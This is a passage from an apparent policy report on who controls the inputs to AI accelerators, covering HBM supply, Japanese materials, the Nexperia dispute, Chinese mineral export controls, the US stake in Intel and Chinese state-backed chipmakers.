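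Ordinary DRAM also has more suppliers than HBM. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives Samsung 38% of the market, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and the Chinese company CXMT 9%. Those four shares give an HHI of about 2,800, compared with about 3,900 for HBM. A country cut off from foreign HBM can therefore still buy plenty of ordinary memory, but accelerators would run much more slowly with it.

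Nvidia also limits who can supply it. Each HBM product must match a particular accelerator's wiring and timing, and Nvidia tests it before buying it. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that this approval, and the share of orders that comes with it, replaced factory capacity as the real constraint in 2026. Nvidia approved all three makers for its Rubin accelerators in June, but early estimates still gave SK Hynix 60–70% of the orders. If all three makers have sold out, however, capacity is still a constraint, because approving more of their products would not add any memory. Approval would still matter if a government stopped one maker's sales, because a replacement would need both spare capacity and Nvidia's approval.

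Memory has also become the largest part of what designers spend on components. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the four largest American designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025:

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Advanced packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
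| Auxiliary components | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

The ranges in brackets allow for error in the cost of that one component. Memory's two ranges don't overlap, so the increase is probably real. But they would overlap slightly if Epoch AI had also misjudged all the other costs in the least favourable direction. The designers' total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of that rise.

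### Small inputs with one supplier or many

The auxiliary components in the table include the board under the chip and the parts that deliver power. Doubling all their prices would raise the total cost of an accelerator's components by only about 10%. But if one essential part became unavailable, manufacturers could not finish any accelerators until they found a substitute. A part's usefulness for control therefore depends much less on its price than on how quickly another company could supply it.

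| Input | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Package substrate | Connects the packaged chip to the server's circuit board | Ibiden and Shinko (Japan), Unimicron (Taiwan), AT&S (Austria) and others |
| Insulating film | Separates the layers of wiring in the substrate | Ajinomoto (Japan) makes almost all of it |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Stops the substrate from warping as it heats | Nitto Boseki (Japan) makes most of it |
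| EUV photoresist | Coats the wafer and reacts to the light that prints the pattern | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu (Japan) |
| Neon | Fills the lasers in DUV lithography machines | Gas companies in China, Ukraine, South Korea and elsewhere |
| Power components | Supply the chip with a steady low voltage | Infineon (Germany), Monolithic Power Systems (United States), Renesas (Japan) and others |

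Chipmakers found out how replaceable neon was in 2022. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon and stopped work after Russia invaded. Prices rose several-fold, but chip factories kept running on stored gas, recycling and supplies from other countries. The shortfall after such a loss depends on how far other producers can expand:

remaining supply = (1 − share lost) × (1 + increase by other producers)

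If half the supply disappears and the remaining producers raise output by 40%, buyers still have 0.5 × 1.4 = 70% of the original amount. They can manage the shortfall for a while by drawing on stocks or using less. So production of an input can be quite concentrated and still give a government little lasting control.

Designers can also change suppliers of power components. In late 2024, analysts reported that Nvidia was moving its orders for these components, used with its Blackwell accelerators, from Monolithic Power Systems to Infineon and Renesas. A government with authority over only one of these companies could cause a delay, but Nvidia could buy from the others.

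Insulating film is much harder to replace. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, developed the film in the 1990s, and substrate makers have designed their processes around it. No other supplier comes close. When substrates made with the film ran short in 2021, Intel and AMD could not easily switch to another kind. That shortage came mostly from a lack of substrate factories, but an order stopping Ajinomoto's exports would hit all of those factories at once. The Japanese government has the legal power to give such an order, although it would also hurt the customers of Japan's own substrate makers.

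Japan has already restricted exports of an easily replaced material and a hard-to-replace one at the same time. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual licences to sell hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and a specialised plastic film to South Korea. South Korean chipmakers turned to domestic and other foreign producers of hydrogen fluoride, a chemical that cleans and etches wafers, and their imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. They made far less progress in replacing EUV photoresist, which they continued to buy from Japanese companies, partly through a plant in Belgium. Japan granted enough licences to keep the South Korean factories running, so the restriction did not fully test their dependence. Japan removed the special requirements in 2023, by which time its hydrogen fluoride producers had lost much of their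 South Korean business.

A fund backed by the Japanese government bought JSR in 2024, saying it wanted to help consolidate the country's chip-materials industry. Ownership lets the fund influence investment and mergers, but Japan restricted photoresist exports in 2019 without owning any of the producers.

### Nexperia: a company divided between two governments

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips for cars and household electronics. Its European factories made most of the wafers, and a plant in Dongguan, China, packaged about 70% of the finished chips. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, has owned Nexperia since 2019.

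On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods. His order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions but gave the state no shares. The Dutch government cited serious governance failures and a danger to Europe's technological knowledge. According to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*, it alleged that Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also Nexperia's chief executive, had a conflict of interest and had tried to dismiss three non-Chinese board members. In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

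American export controls also put pressure on Nexperia. Wingtech was already on the Entity List, and the day before the Dutch order, the United States extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Nexperia risked losing American supplies for as long as Wingtech owned it. The United States suspended this extension in November.

China responded on 4 October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese operations to export their chips. Within weeks Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada. Each chip cost only a few cents, and other companies made similar ones. But carmakers test and approve every component, which can take months, so they could not replace Nexperia's chips straight away.

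The Dutch headquarters then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, claiming that the Chinese subsidiary had refused to pay for them. China allowed exports for civilian use to resume in November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The suspension ended only the minister's intervention. A court had also stripped Wingtech of control, and the company remained split, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*, a Reuters report. Cybernews describes the suspension as returning control of Nexperia to China, but the court's measures continued.

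By late 2026 Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries no longer obeyed its headquarters. They were approving Chinese wafer suppliers and already producing chips on 12-inch wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the rest of the company was adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers.

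Courts in the two countries had also issued conflicting orders:

- In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until 2029, which prevents the company from selling or reorganising them.
- On 2 November the Dongguan court barred Nexperia from selling certain shares and intellectual property, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.
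- On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to use that ruling against Nexperia and to withdraw two claims from a Chinese lawsuit. Fines for disobeying could reach €300 million.

Wingtech says the Amsterdam ruling has no legal effect in China and plans to appeal, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Dutch court allowed the managers it had appointed to look for outside investors. Wingtech claims the managers proposed leaving it with the Chinese business and selling control of the rest, but the managers deny that they are preparing to divide Nexperia.

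The Dutch government and courts could replace Nexperia's managers, protect its intellectual property and keep its European equipment from leaving, but they could not make the Dongguan plant export chips. China could hold back finished chips but could not order European factories to send more wafers. China's action took effect faster because Dongguan was the last production step for most of the chips and carmakers had only small stocks. Over the following year, each side started building the part of production it lacked.

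The Nexperia dispute shows that an emergency order over a parent company may not keep production going if another government controls an essential factory. TSMC is less exposed to this problem because its best chip factories and its advanced packaging are in Taiwan. SK Hynix makes HBM in South Korea but much of its ordinary DRAM in Wuxi, China. If South Korea ordered the company to restrict HBM, China could put pressure on the Wuxi factory in return. The dispute doesn't show how difficult it would be to replace either company, because Nexperia's chips were simple and had competitors.

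### China's controls on minerals

China has retaliated mainly by restricting minerals that it refines for much of the world. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium production, and China makes nearly all of the world's new supply. The rare earths are 17 metallic elements, several of which go into strong permanent magnets. China refines 91% of rare earths and makes 94% of the magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) puts China's refining share at about 70%, which is closer to the usual estimate of its share of mining. Other countries have deposits, but building mines and refineries takes years, and Chinese producers can undercut newcomers.

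| Introduced | Measure | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users and uses |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

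China announced the December 2024 ban one day after the United States announced its HBM controls. Most observers saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The ban was hard to enforce because antimony from different countries looks the same. American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the following months, and much of that oxide had probably come from China.

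The export licences that China began requiring in April 2025 disrupted production more quickly. They covered dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. China still allowed these exports, but officials examined each application and approved them slowly.

In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over some goods made abroad. The rule would have required a licence for listed foreign products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A foreign machine worth $100 million would reach that limit with

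0.001 × $100,000,000 = $100,000

of such material. The usual American limit for controlled content is 25%, or 250 times as high. China also planned to decide case by case whether to supply rare earths for making logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer. The new rules therefore applied to much of the foreign chip industry, including companies that sold nothing in China. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares them to the extraterritorial controls that the United States has long applied to semiconductors.

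Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He and President Xi Jinping reached an agreement at the end of October. China suspended the October rules for a year, before the part about foreign-made goods took effect. It also suspended the 2024 minerals ban and agreed to issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. The United States dropped the threatened tariff and kept some other tariffs suspended.

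On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of the October rules by two months, a day before the suspension was due to end. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* describes the extension as part of negotiations for a longer trade deal. On 24 November, China extended the suspension of the minerals ban until late January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, told VOA that China had paused measures aimed at the United States but had kept its wider licensing system. Chinese officials can therefore still delay a shipment even if both suspensions continue.

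### How inputs become leverage

A country can gain leverage from an input that earns it little money if its customers need the input to make something much more valuable. China loses little revenue when it withholds magnets, but a foreign factory without them may lose an entire day's production. The threat is strongest before buyers have built up stocks or found other suppliers.

In 2025 this pressure helped to reverse some American controls on chip technology further along the same supply chain. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, while China was slow to issue rare-earth licences. It lifted the restriction in early July, after the two governments agreed to ease their controls. Later that month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 were connected to the agreement on magnets. China still had no access to TSMC's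 best processes or to EUV machines.

Despite the pressure, the United States restricted rented AI chips on 19 November 2026. Beijing had warned of countermeasures, according to a note by the bank UBS quoted by Freedom Bunker, but China still extended the minerals suspension five days later. It may have wanted to protect the wider truce before the next meeting between Trump and Xi. The short extension also leaves China free to restore the ban in January if negotiations fail. These events alone do not show whether the threat discouraged the United States from passing stricter rules.

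A mineral ban would affect accelerator production mostly indirectly. Processor and memory dies are made of silicon, so a gallium shortage would not stop their production, though some power components and optical equipment for data centres contain gallium. Rare earths matter more to chip factories. Lithography machines contain strong rare-earth magnets, and yttrium, one of the seven elements under licence since April 2025, protects the inside of etching machines. Factories could keep using the machines they already had, but toolmakers might struggle to deliver new ones. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American GDP by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01%.

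Using this leverage also encourages customers to reduce their dependence. Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China before a dispute in 2010, and later cut the share to roughly 60% by investing in an Australian producer, using less and recycling more. In 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for some of its products. The guarantee protects the company if Chinese producers lower their prices.

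These alternatives will take time. In November 2026 Trump said the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months, but Freedom Bunker considers this too optimistic and expects China to remain dominant until at least 2030. Until then, China can also use these materials to pressure America's allies, as it reportedly did with Japan over chipmaking equipment.

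## Intel: what a government gains by owning a chipmaker's shares

In August 2025 the United States government agreed to take a stake of nearly 10% in Intel, enough to make it the largest shareholder once it holds all the shares. The government now owns part of the company but has agreed to stay out of its management. Intel designs processors and, unlike Nvidia, also manufactures them. It says it is the only company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge logic chips in the United States. Since 2021 it has been trying to build a foundry business, which could give American chip designers an alternative to TSMC.

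### Grants turned into shares

Intel had already won the public money that paid for the shares. In November 2024 the Biden administration awarded it up to $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. It had also promised Intel about $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. By mid-2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of the first award and was still waiting for the rest. An Intel shareholder, Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, gives the exact amounts in the deal:

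$5.695 billion (CHIPS Act) + $3.174 billion (Secure Enclave) = $8.869 billion

$8.869 billion ÷ 433.323 million shares ≈ $20.47 a share

That was below the market price. President Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion and boasted that the United States had paid nothing for them.

Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* explains that Intel is handing over the shares in stages. On 27 August 2025 Intel received the $5.7 billion, issued about 275 million shares to the Commerce Department and put the other 159 million in escrow. It releases the escrowed shares as the Secure Enclave payments arrive, roughly one share for every $20. In the nine months to 26 September 2026 it released about 24 million, which implies payments of around $480 million. The announced stake of 9.9% includes all the escrowed shares. Without them, the government initially held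 only about 6.3%.

If Intel stops being eligible for the payments, the department receives half of the remaining shares for free and Intel cancels the other half.

The government also received a warrant, a right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each until August 2030. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%. At the share price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, that would give the government a gain of

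($62.54 − $20) × 240.5 million ≈ $10.2 billion

at the expense of the other shareholders. The warrant doesn't forbid Intel to sell control of its factories, but it makes a sale expensive.

In exchange, the government gave up conditions more closely tied to production. Under the 2024 agreement, Intel would receive money as it reached construction and production milestones, and the department could suspend or end payments if a project missed its completion date. Intel had said in July 2025 that it was slowing construction in Ohio. The new agreement removed the milestones for the $5.7 billion, along with the government's rights to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or share in the profits. Intel's Secure Enclave obligations remained. The CHIPS Act's own restrictions, such as the limit on expansion in China, presumably did too, because the department could release Intel only as far as the law allowed.

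The stake has done well as an investment. The full holding was worth $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, about three times the agreed price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). Its value had peaked at $61.7 billion in June.

### How the offer reached Intel's board

The government pressured Intel before it owned any of the company. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing", and his administration held back the remaining grants to renegotiate them. On 7 August he demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump later said he had told Tan the United States should be given 10% of Intel, and that Tan had agreed to consider it. Tan did not mention the idea when he reported to his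 board on 14 August, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Paisner obtained Intel's records of what followed and used them in a lawsuit against the directors and the Commerce Department. Some passages the parties had blacked out became public on 17 June 2026, according to The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump’s industrial agenda*. WIRED published further details from the notes and minutes in November.

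On 18 August 2025 David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's report on Intel's notes of the call. Shapiro said Trump expected to announce a deal on those terms that Friday. He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also asked Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including in its dealings with customers.

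The directors first heard of the demand on 20 August, according to Paisner. The minutes show that they found the proposed economic terms unattractive. They approved the deal two days later, and Paisner alleges that they had no legal opinion on whether it was lawful.

Only Intel's staff took these notes, and Shapiro has not publicly given his own account. But Intel had little reason to exaggerate the threat, because its staff wrote the notes before anyone had sued and the company now defends the agreement.

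### The lawsuit

Paisner filed his suit in a Delaware state court on 5 March 2026. It is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf because the directors won't. He wants the court to cancel the government's shares. The Commerce Department moved the case to the federal court in Delaware on 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel and the department have asked the court to dismiss the suit, and a judge will hear the case on 10 December.

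Paisner argues that the directors gave away a tenth of the company under threat, for money Intel had already earned or had a right to receive. He also objects to the voting terms. The department received voting shares, although Intel could have issued non-voting ones. Because the department must generally vote as the board recommends, the directors who approved the deal gained a large block of votes against any shareholder who might try to replace them.

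Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). By the end of June 2025, Intel had asked for $850 million that it had earned but not received, about 15% of the $5.7 billion. The rest depended on future milestones, and Intel needed cash after losing $19 billion in 2024. Early payment without conditions was therefore worth something, though not necessarily 10% of the company. But the lawyers' reply doesn't answer the complaint that the government had created part of the uncertainty by withholding the grants.

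The court may also have to decide whether the government could lawfully take the shares. The Justice Department, which represents Commerce, says the CHIPS Act expressly allows the deal. Commerce relies on its power to make agreements "on such terms as the secretary considers appropriate". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also told the court that federal law authorised the deal, according to Fortune (2026).

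Paisner answers that neither the CHIPS Act nor any other law mentions buying shares in a company such as Intel. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, notes that Congress did not adopt an amendment to the act, proposed by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, that would have required equity stakes. This is limited evidence for Paisner's view, because Congress could have rejected a requirement while leaving the department free to ask for shares. A better argument is that Congress has explicitly given another agency, the Development Finance Corporation, the power to hold equity, and could have done the same in the CHIPS Act.

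Intel's consent makes the deal harder to challenge. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills against their owners' wishes, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts that case with the recent stakes, which the companies formally agreed to, though some perhaps under duress. A company that has agreed to a deal rarely sues to undo it, which leaves the challenge to a shareholder. Even so, Intel warned investors that a court or another branch of government might later find the transaction void.

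### Stakes in other chip companies

The outcome could affect many other deals. The Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* counts 31 government equity deals in industries from steel to rocket motors. The Commerce Department has used the CHIPS Act as the basis for more than a dozen of them, all in semiconductors and quantum computing. These include letters of intent with seven companies in July 2026, worth $874 million in total. By the summer of 2026, the department's holdings included GlobalFoundries, the quantum-computing companies PsiQuantum and Diraq, and Anderon, a quantum subsidiary of IBM.

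These stakes add almost nothing to American control over AI accelerators. GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre and more advanced processes in 2018, so it can't make the processor dies, and quantum computers are a different technology. An earlier deal could matter more. In December 2025 the department agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines. If xLight succeeds, the United States would own part of a supplier that ASML might need. But ASML now has its own light sources, and xLight hasn't yet proved its technology in a factory.

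The Council on Foreign Relations questions the legal basis of the wider programme, since earlier governments used the same laws for grants, subsidies and loans. It also complains that the administration has disclosed little about how it structures the deals. Asianet Newsable, summarising an investigation by Fortune, reports that four agencies hold the stakes and that none keeps a complete list. The government also held shares in many companies after the 2008 financial crisis, but at that time Congress created a special inspector general to oversee them.

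### What the shares allow

Intel's announcement describes the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government has other ways to do most of what a controlling owner might want:

| Aim | As a shareholder of Intel | By other means |
|---|---|---|
| Have Intel fill a government order first | No right to give orders | Defense Production Act |
| Stop Intel from supplying a foreign customer | No right to choose customers | Export licence or Entity List |
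| See production or customer records | No information rights | BIS reporting rules and compulsory industry surveys |
| Replace the chief executive | Must generally vote with the board | Public or financial pressure |
| Keep the foundry business under Intel's control | Warrant makes a sale expensive | Security review if the buyer is foreign |

The powers in the right-hand column do not depend on the shares. The president could use the Defense Production Act at Intel's Arizona factory, just as he could at TSMC's. BIS could stop Intel from selling a controlled chip to a Chinese customer even if the government sold its entire stake.

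The voting agreement lets the department vote as it likes only on matters that could endanger the funding agreement or Intel's relationship with Washington. Even then, it would have less than 10% of the votes and would need other shareholders to vote with it. The government therefore doesn't fully control the votes attached to its own shares, although The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* reports that Trump wrote that the United States "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL".

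The events of August 2025 also suggest that the government's influence did not come from its shares. Trump demanded Tan's resignation when the government owned no part of Intel, and dropped the demand as the two sides worked out the deal. The deal weakened the threat to Intel's grants by paying out $5.7 billion, though the government can still delay or dispute the remaining Secure Enclave money. It also doesn't need shares to criticise Intel's managers in public, offer the company contracts or encourage customers to use its factories.

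Nvidia's experience shows how much of this influence a government can have without owning shares. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive and returned eleven days later, on 23 November 2026, after Trump had publicly urged the board to rehire him. Nvidia said senior American officials had helped convince its directors that his return posed no risk to national security. The government holds no comparable stake in Nvidia, but the company needs government licences to sell to China, and its directors could hardly ignore the president's wishes.

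Owning shares might still give officials informal access. Intel's managers have a reason to take calls from their largest shareholder, and Shapiro's remark about customers suggests that the administration meant to help the company. Four weeks after the government's deal, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Huang said at the time that the administration had played no part in Nvidia's investment.

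If government backing brings Intel more foundry customers, the stake could eventually make the industry less dependent on TSMC. A second supplier would protect American designers if Taiwan's factories stopped production. Foreign buyers would gain little new freedom, since American export law covers both companies.

### When the regulator is also an owner

The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also licenses chip exports through BIS. Each $1 increase in Intel's share price adds about $433 million to the value of the full holding. China provided about 29% of Intel's revenue in 2024, so stricter limits on selling processors there would probably reduce the value of the department's investment. The department also investigates whether imported chips threaten national security, and its findings can lead to tariffs that help Intel compete with foreign foundries.

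The charge on Nvidia's sales to China creates a more direct conflict of interest, because the government collects it only if officials allow the sales. Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* treats the charge and the Intel stake as parts of the same pattern. A shareholding is less tied to any single licence, but it gives the government an interest in almost everything that affects the company's profits, including how its competitors perform.

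Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told The Cable that the government has many ways to favour companies it partly owns over rivals with better products. No public evidence shows that the Intel stake has changed a licensing decision, but such evidence would be hard to find because BIS rarely explains individual decisions. The president's personal finances add to the concern. Asianet Newsable reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. No one has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust managed by his children holds his assets.

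Supporters of the stakes reply that private investors won't pay for enough chip factories in the United States. Sanjay Patnaik of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, doubts that the country would get them without public support. Supporters also point out that Chinese state funds have long invested in chipmakers, and that shares let taxpayers profit from a recovery their grants helped bring about. These are reasons to support Intel and to take shares rather than give the money away, but the department that regulates the industry doesn't have to hold the shares, since a separate fund could earn the same profit.

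The stake could also reduce Intel's sales outside the United States, as the company warned investors. Those sales made up about three-quarters of its revenue in 2024.

### Board seats, vetoes and full ownership

Other governments have taken more control over a technology company than the United States took over Intel.

| Company | State ownership | What the owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9%, including shares in escrow | Hold the shares and generally vote with the board; use the warrant if Intel gives up control of its foundry |
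| TSMC | About 6%, held by a Taiwanese state fund | Vote freely and take part in board meetings |
| Rapidus | A direct investment and a golden share, held for the Japanese government | Veto specified decisions |
| Crypto AG | All of it, secretly held by American and West German intelligence | Choose the managers and alter the product |

Taiwan's government supplied nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, when private investors were reluctant, and later sold most of its shares. It still holds one of the ten board seats. Its representative can learn about TSMC's plans early and argue against them, which the American government can't do at Intel. But a director has only one vote and must act in the interests of the whole company. When Taiwan wanted to keep TSMC's newest processes at home, it relied on its power to approve investments abroad. The shareholding mattered most at the beginning,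 when it helped create a supplier that Taiwan could later regulate.

Japan is trying to do the same with Rapidus, which aims to begin mass production of 2-nanometre chips in the financial year that starts in April 2027. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion. The government plans to provide about ¥2.9 trillion by March 2028, roughly 400 times as much, including a direct investment of ¥100 billion. It also receives a golden share, which is intended to keep the company and its technology out of foreign hands.

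A golden share can affect production if its terms cover the right decisions. The United States took one in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. In September 2025 US Steel abandoned a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after Lutnick threatened to use the government's veto. But a veto can only block decisions, so Japan can't use one to make Rapidus's process work or persuade Nvidia to place an order. Japan has more influence through its funding, because Rapidus can't finish its factory without further public payments. Japan could also use its export law, instead of the golden share, to stop Rapidus from supplying a particular foreign customer.

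Full ownership gives a government much more power over what a company makes. States openly own companies in some strategic industries, including uranium enrichment, but the owners of Crypto AG kept their role secret. This Swiss company sold cipher machines for diplomatic and military messages to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought it in 1970 for $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the details in 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history.

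American and German cryptologists supplied weakened encryption methods for many of the machines. Messages still looked scrambled, but the two countries' agencies could decipher them far more quickly than customers believed. Some friendly countries received secure versions. The owners could choose which version each customer got, hide the weakening from most employees and remove engineers who came too close to discovering it. In 1977, the company dismissed an engineer who had fixed weaknesses in machines used by Syria.

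The Americans had some of this influence before they owned the company. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had agreed in the 1950s to limit sales of his best machines, and the US National Security Agency designed the inner workings of a model that went on sale in 1967. Buying the company preserved the arrangement when Hagelin, by then in his late seventies, was ready to give up the business. The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1993, after Iran had imprisoned one of the company's salesmen and the risk of exposure had grown. The CIA owned the company until 2018.

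Intel's agreement does not give the American government this kind of access to chip designs. The government's stake is public, however, so foreign customers can worry about interference even if none takes place. Suspicion was enough to limit the Crypto AG operation, because the Soviet Union and China distrusted the company's Western connections and never bought its machines.

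## Huawei and SMIC: state-backed production outside foreign control

China's own accelerator supply chain is almost as concentrated as the foreign one. Huawei designs most Chinese AI accelerators, SMIC now manufactures most of their processor dies, and CXMT is becoming the main domestic source of HBM. Chinese state bodies own large stakes in SMIC and CXMT and pay for much of Huawei's expansion. Foreign governments can't direct these companies, so they rely mainly on restricting the machines and parts that China still imports.

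### Who owns the companies

Huawei says its employees own it. Legally, a trade-union committee holds about 99% of the parent company, and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds the rest. Employees get "virtual shares" that pay dividends, but most employees have to sell them back when they leave. In *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019), the academics Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued that Chinese trade unions answer to the Communist Party, so if a union really owned Huawei, the company would in effect belong to the state. Huawei replied that the committee is only a legal vehicle for the share scheme, and that employee shareholders elect the body that chooses the board.

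Public money is a clearer link between Huawei and the state. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion from the national and Shenzhen governments for chip factories. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believe that Huawei owns and runs several new factories and created the toolmaker SiCarrier. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* says the ownership of two such factories is unclear, which makes it harder for foreign officials to know which companies to restrict.

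Several state bodies own parts of SMIC. At the end of 2024 the state telecoms group Datang held about 14% and the national chip fund about 8%, and SMIC said that no shareholder controlled it. The state has a much larger share of SMIC Southern, the subsidiary that makes SMIC's most advanced chips. After an investment round in May 2020, SMIC itself held 38.5% of the subsidiary, while two national funds and two Shanghai funds together held

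14.6% + 23.1% + 12.3% + 11.5% = 61.5%

China started its first national chip fund in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan, the second in 2019 with about 204 billion and the third in 2024 with 344 billion, more than the first two combined. The finance ministry, state banks and state companies supply most of the money. Some public investments have failed, including a foundry in Wuhan that promised 7-nanometre chips but collapsed without producing any commercially. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had managed the national fund.

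CXMT began in 2016 with backing from the city of Hefei. Its 2025 listing prospectus showed that the second national fund held nearly 9% of the company and Anhui province's investment company held nearly 8%, and it named no controlling shareholder. Patel and colleagues estimate that the national fund invested about $2 billion in CXMT.

### How Beijing directs demand

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The *Financial Times* reported that some local governments had also halved electricity bills for data centres with Chinese chips, which helps offset the cost of the extra power these chips use.

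The pressure on private companies is less formal. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. Regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia while publicly raising security concerns about its products. Ding and other officials had reportedly taken offence when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" product. The account relies on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with how regulators steered buyers away from the H20.

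Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed orders. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to dominate chip sales for Chinese AI servers.

Beijing applies the same method to chipmaking equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. This gives Chinese toolmakers customers and factory experience before their machines can match foreign ones.

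### How many accelerators China makes

Huawei doesn't publish its output, so analysts have to estimate it. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate the supply of processor dies and memory, subtract manufacturing losses, and calculate that Huawei made 805,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025. Epoch AI compares several estimates and chooses about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis explains its figure in far more detail than the others do. The broker Bernstein estimates 700,000, and the US Commerce Department estimates only 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would exclude those that used diverted TSMC dies or South Korean HBM.

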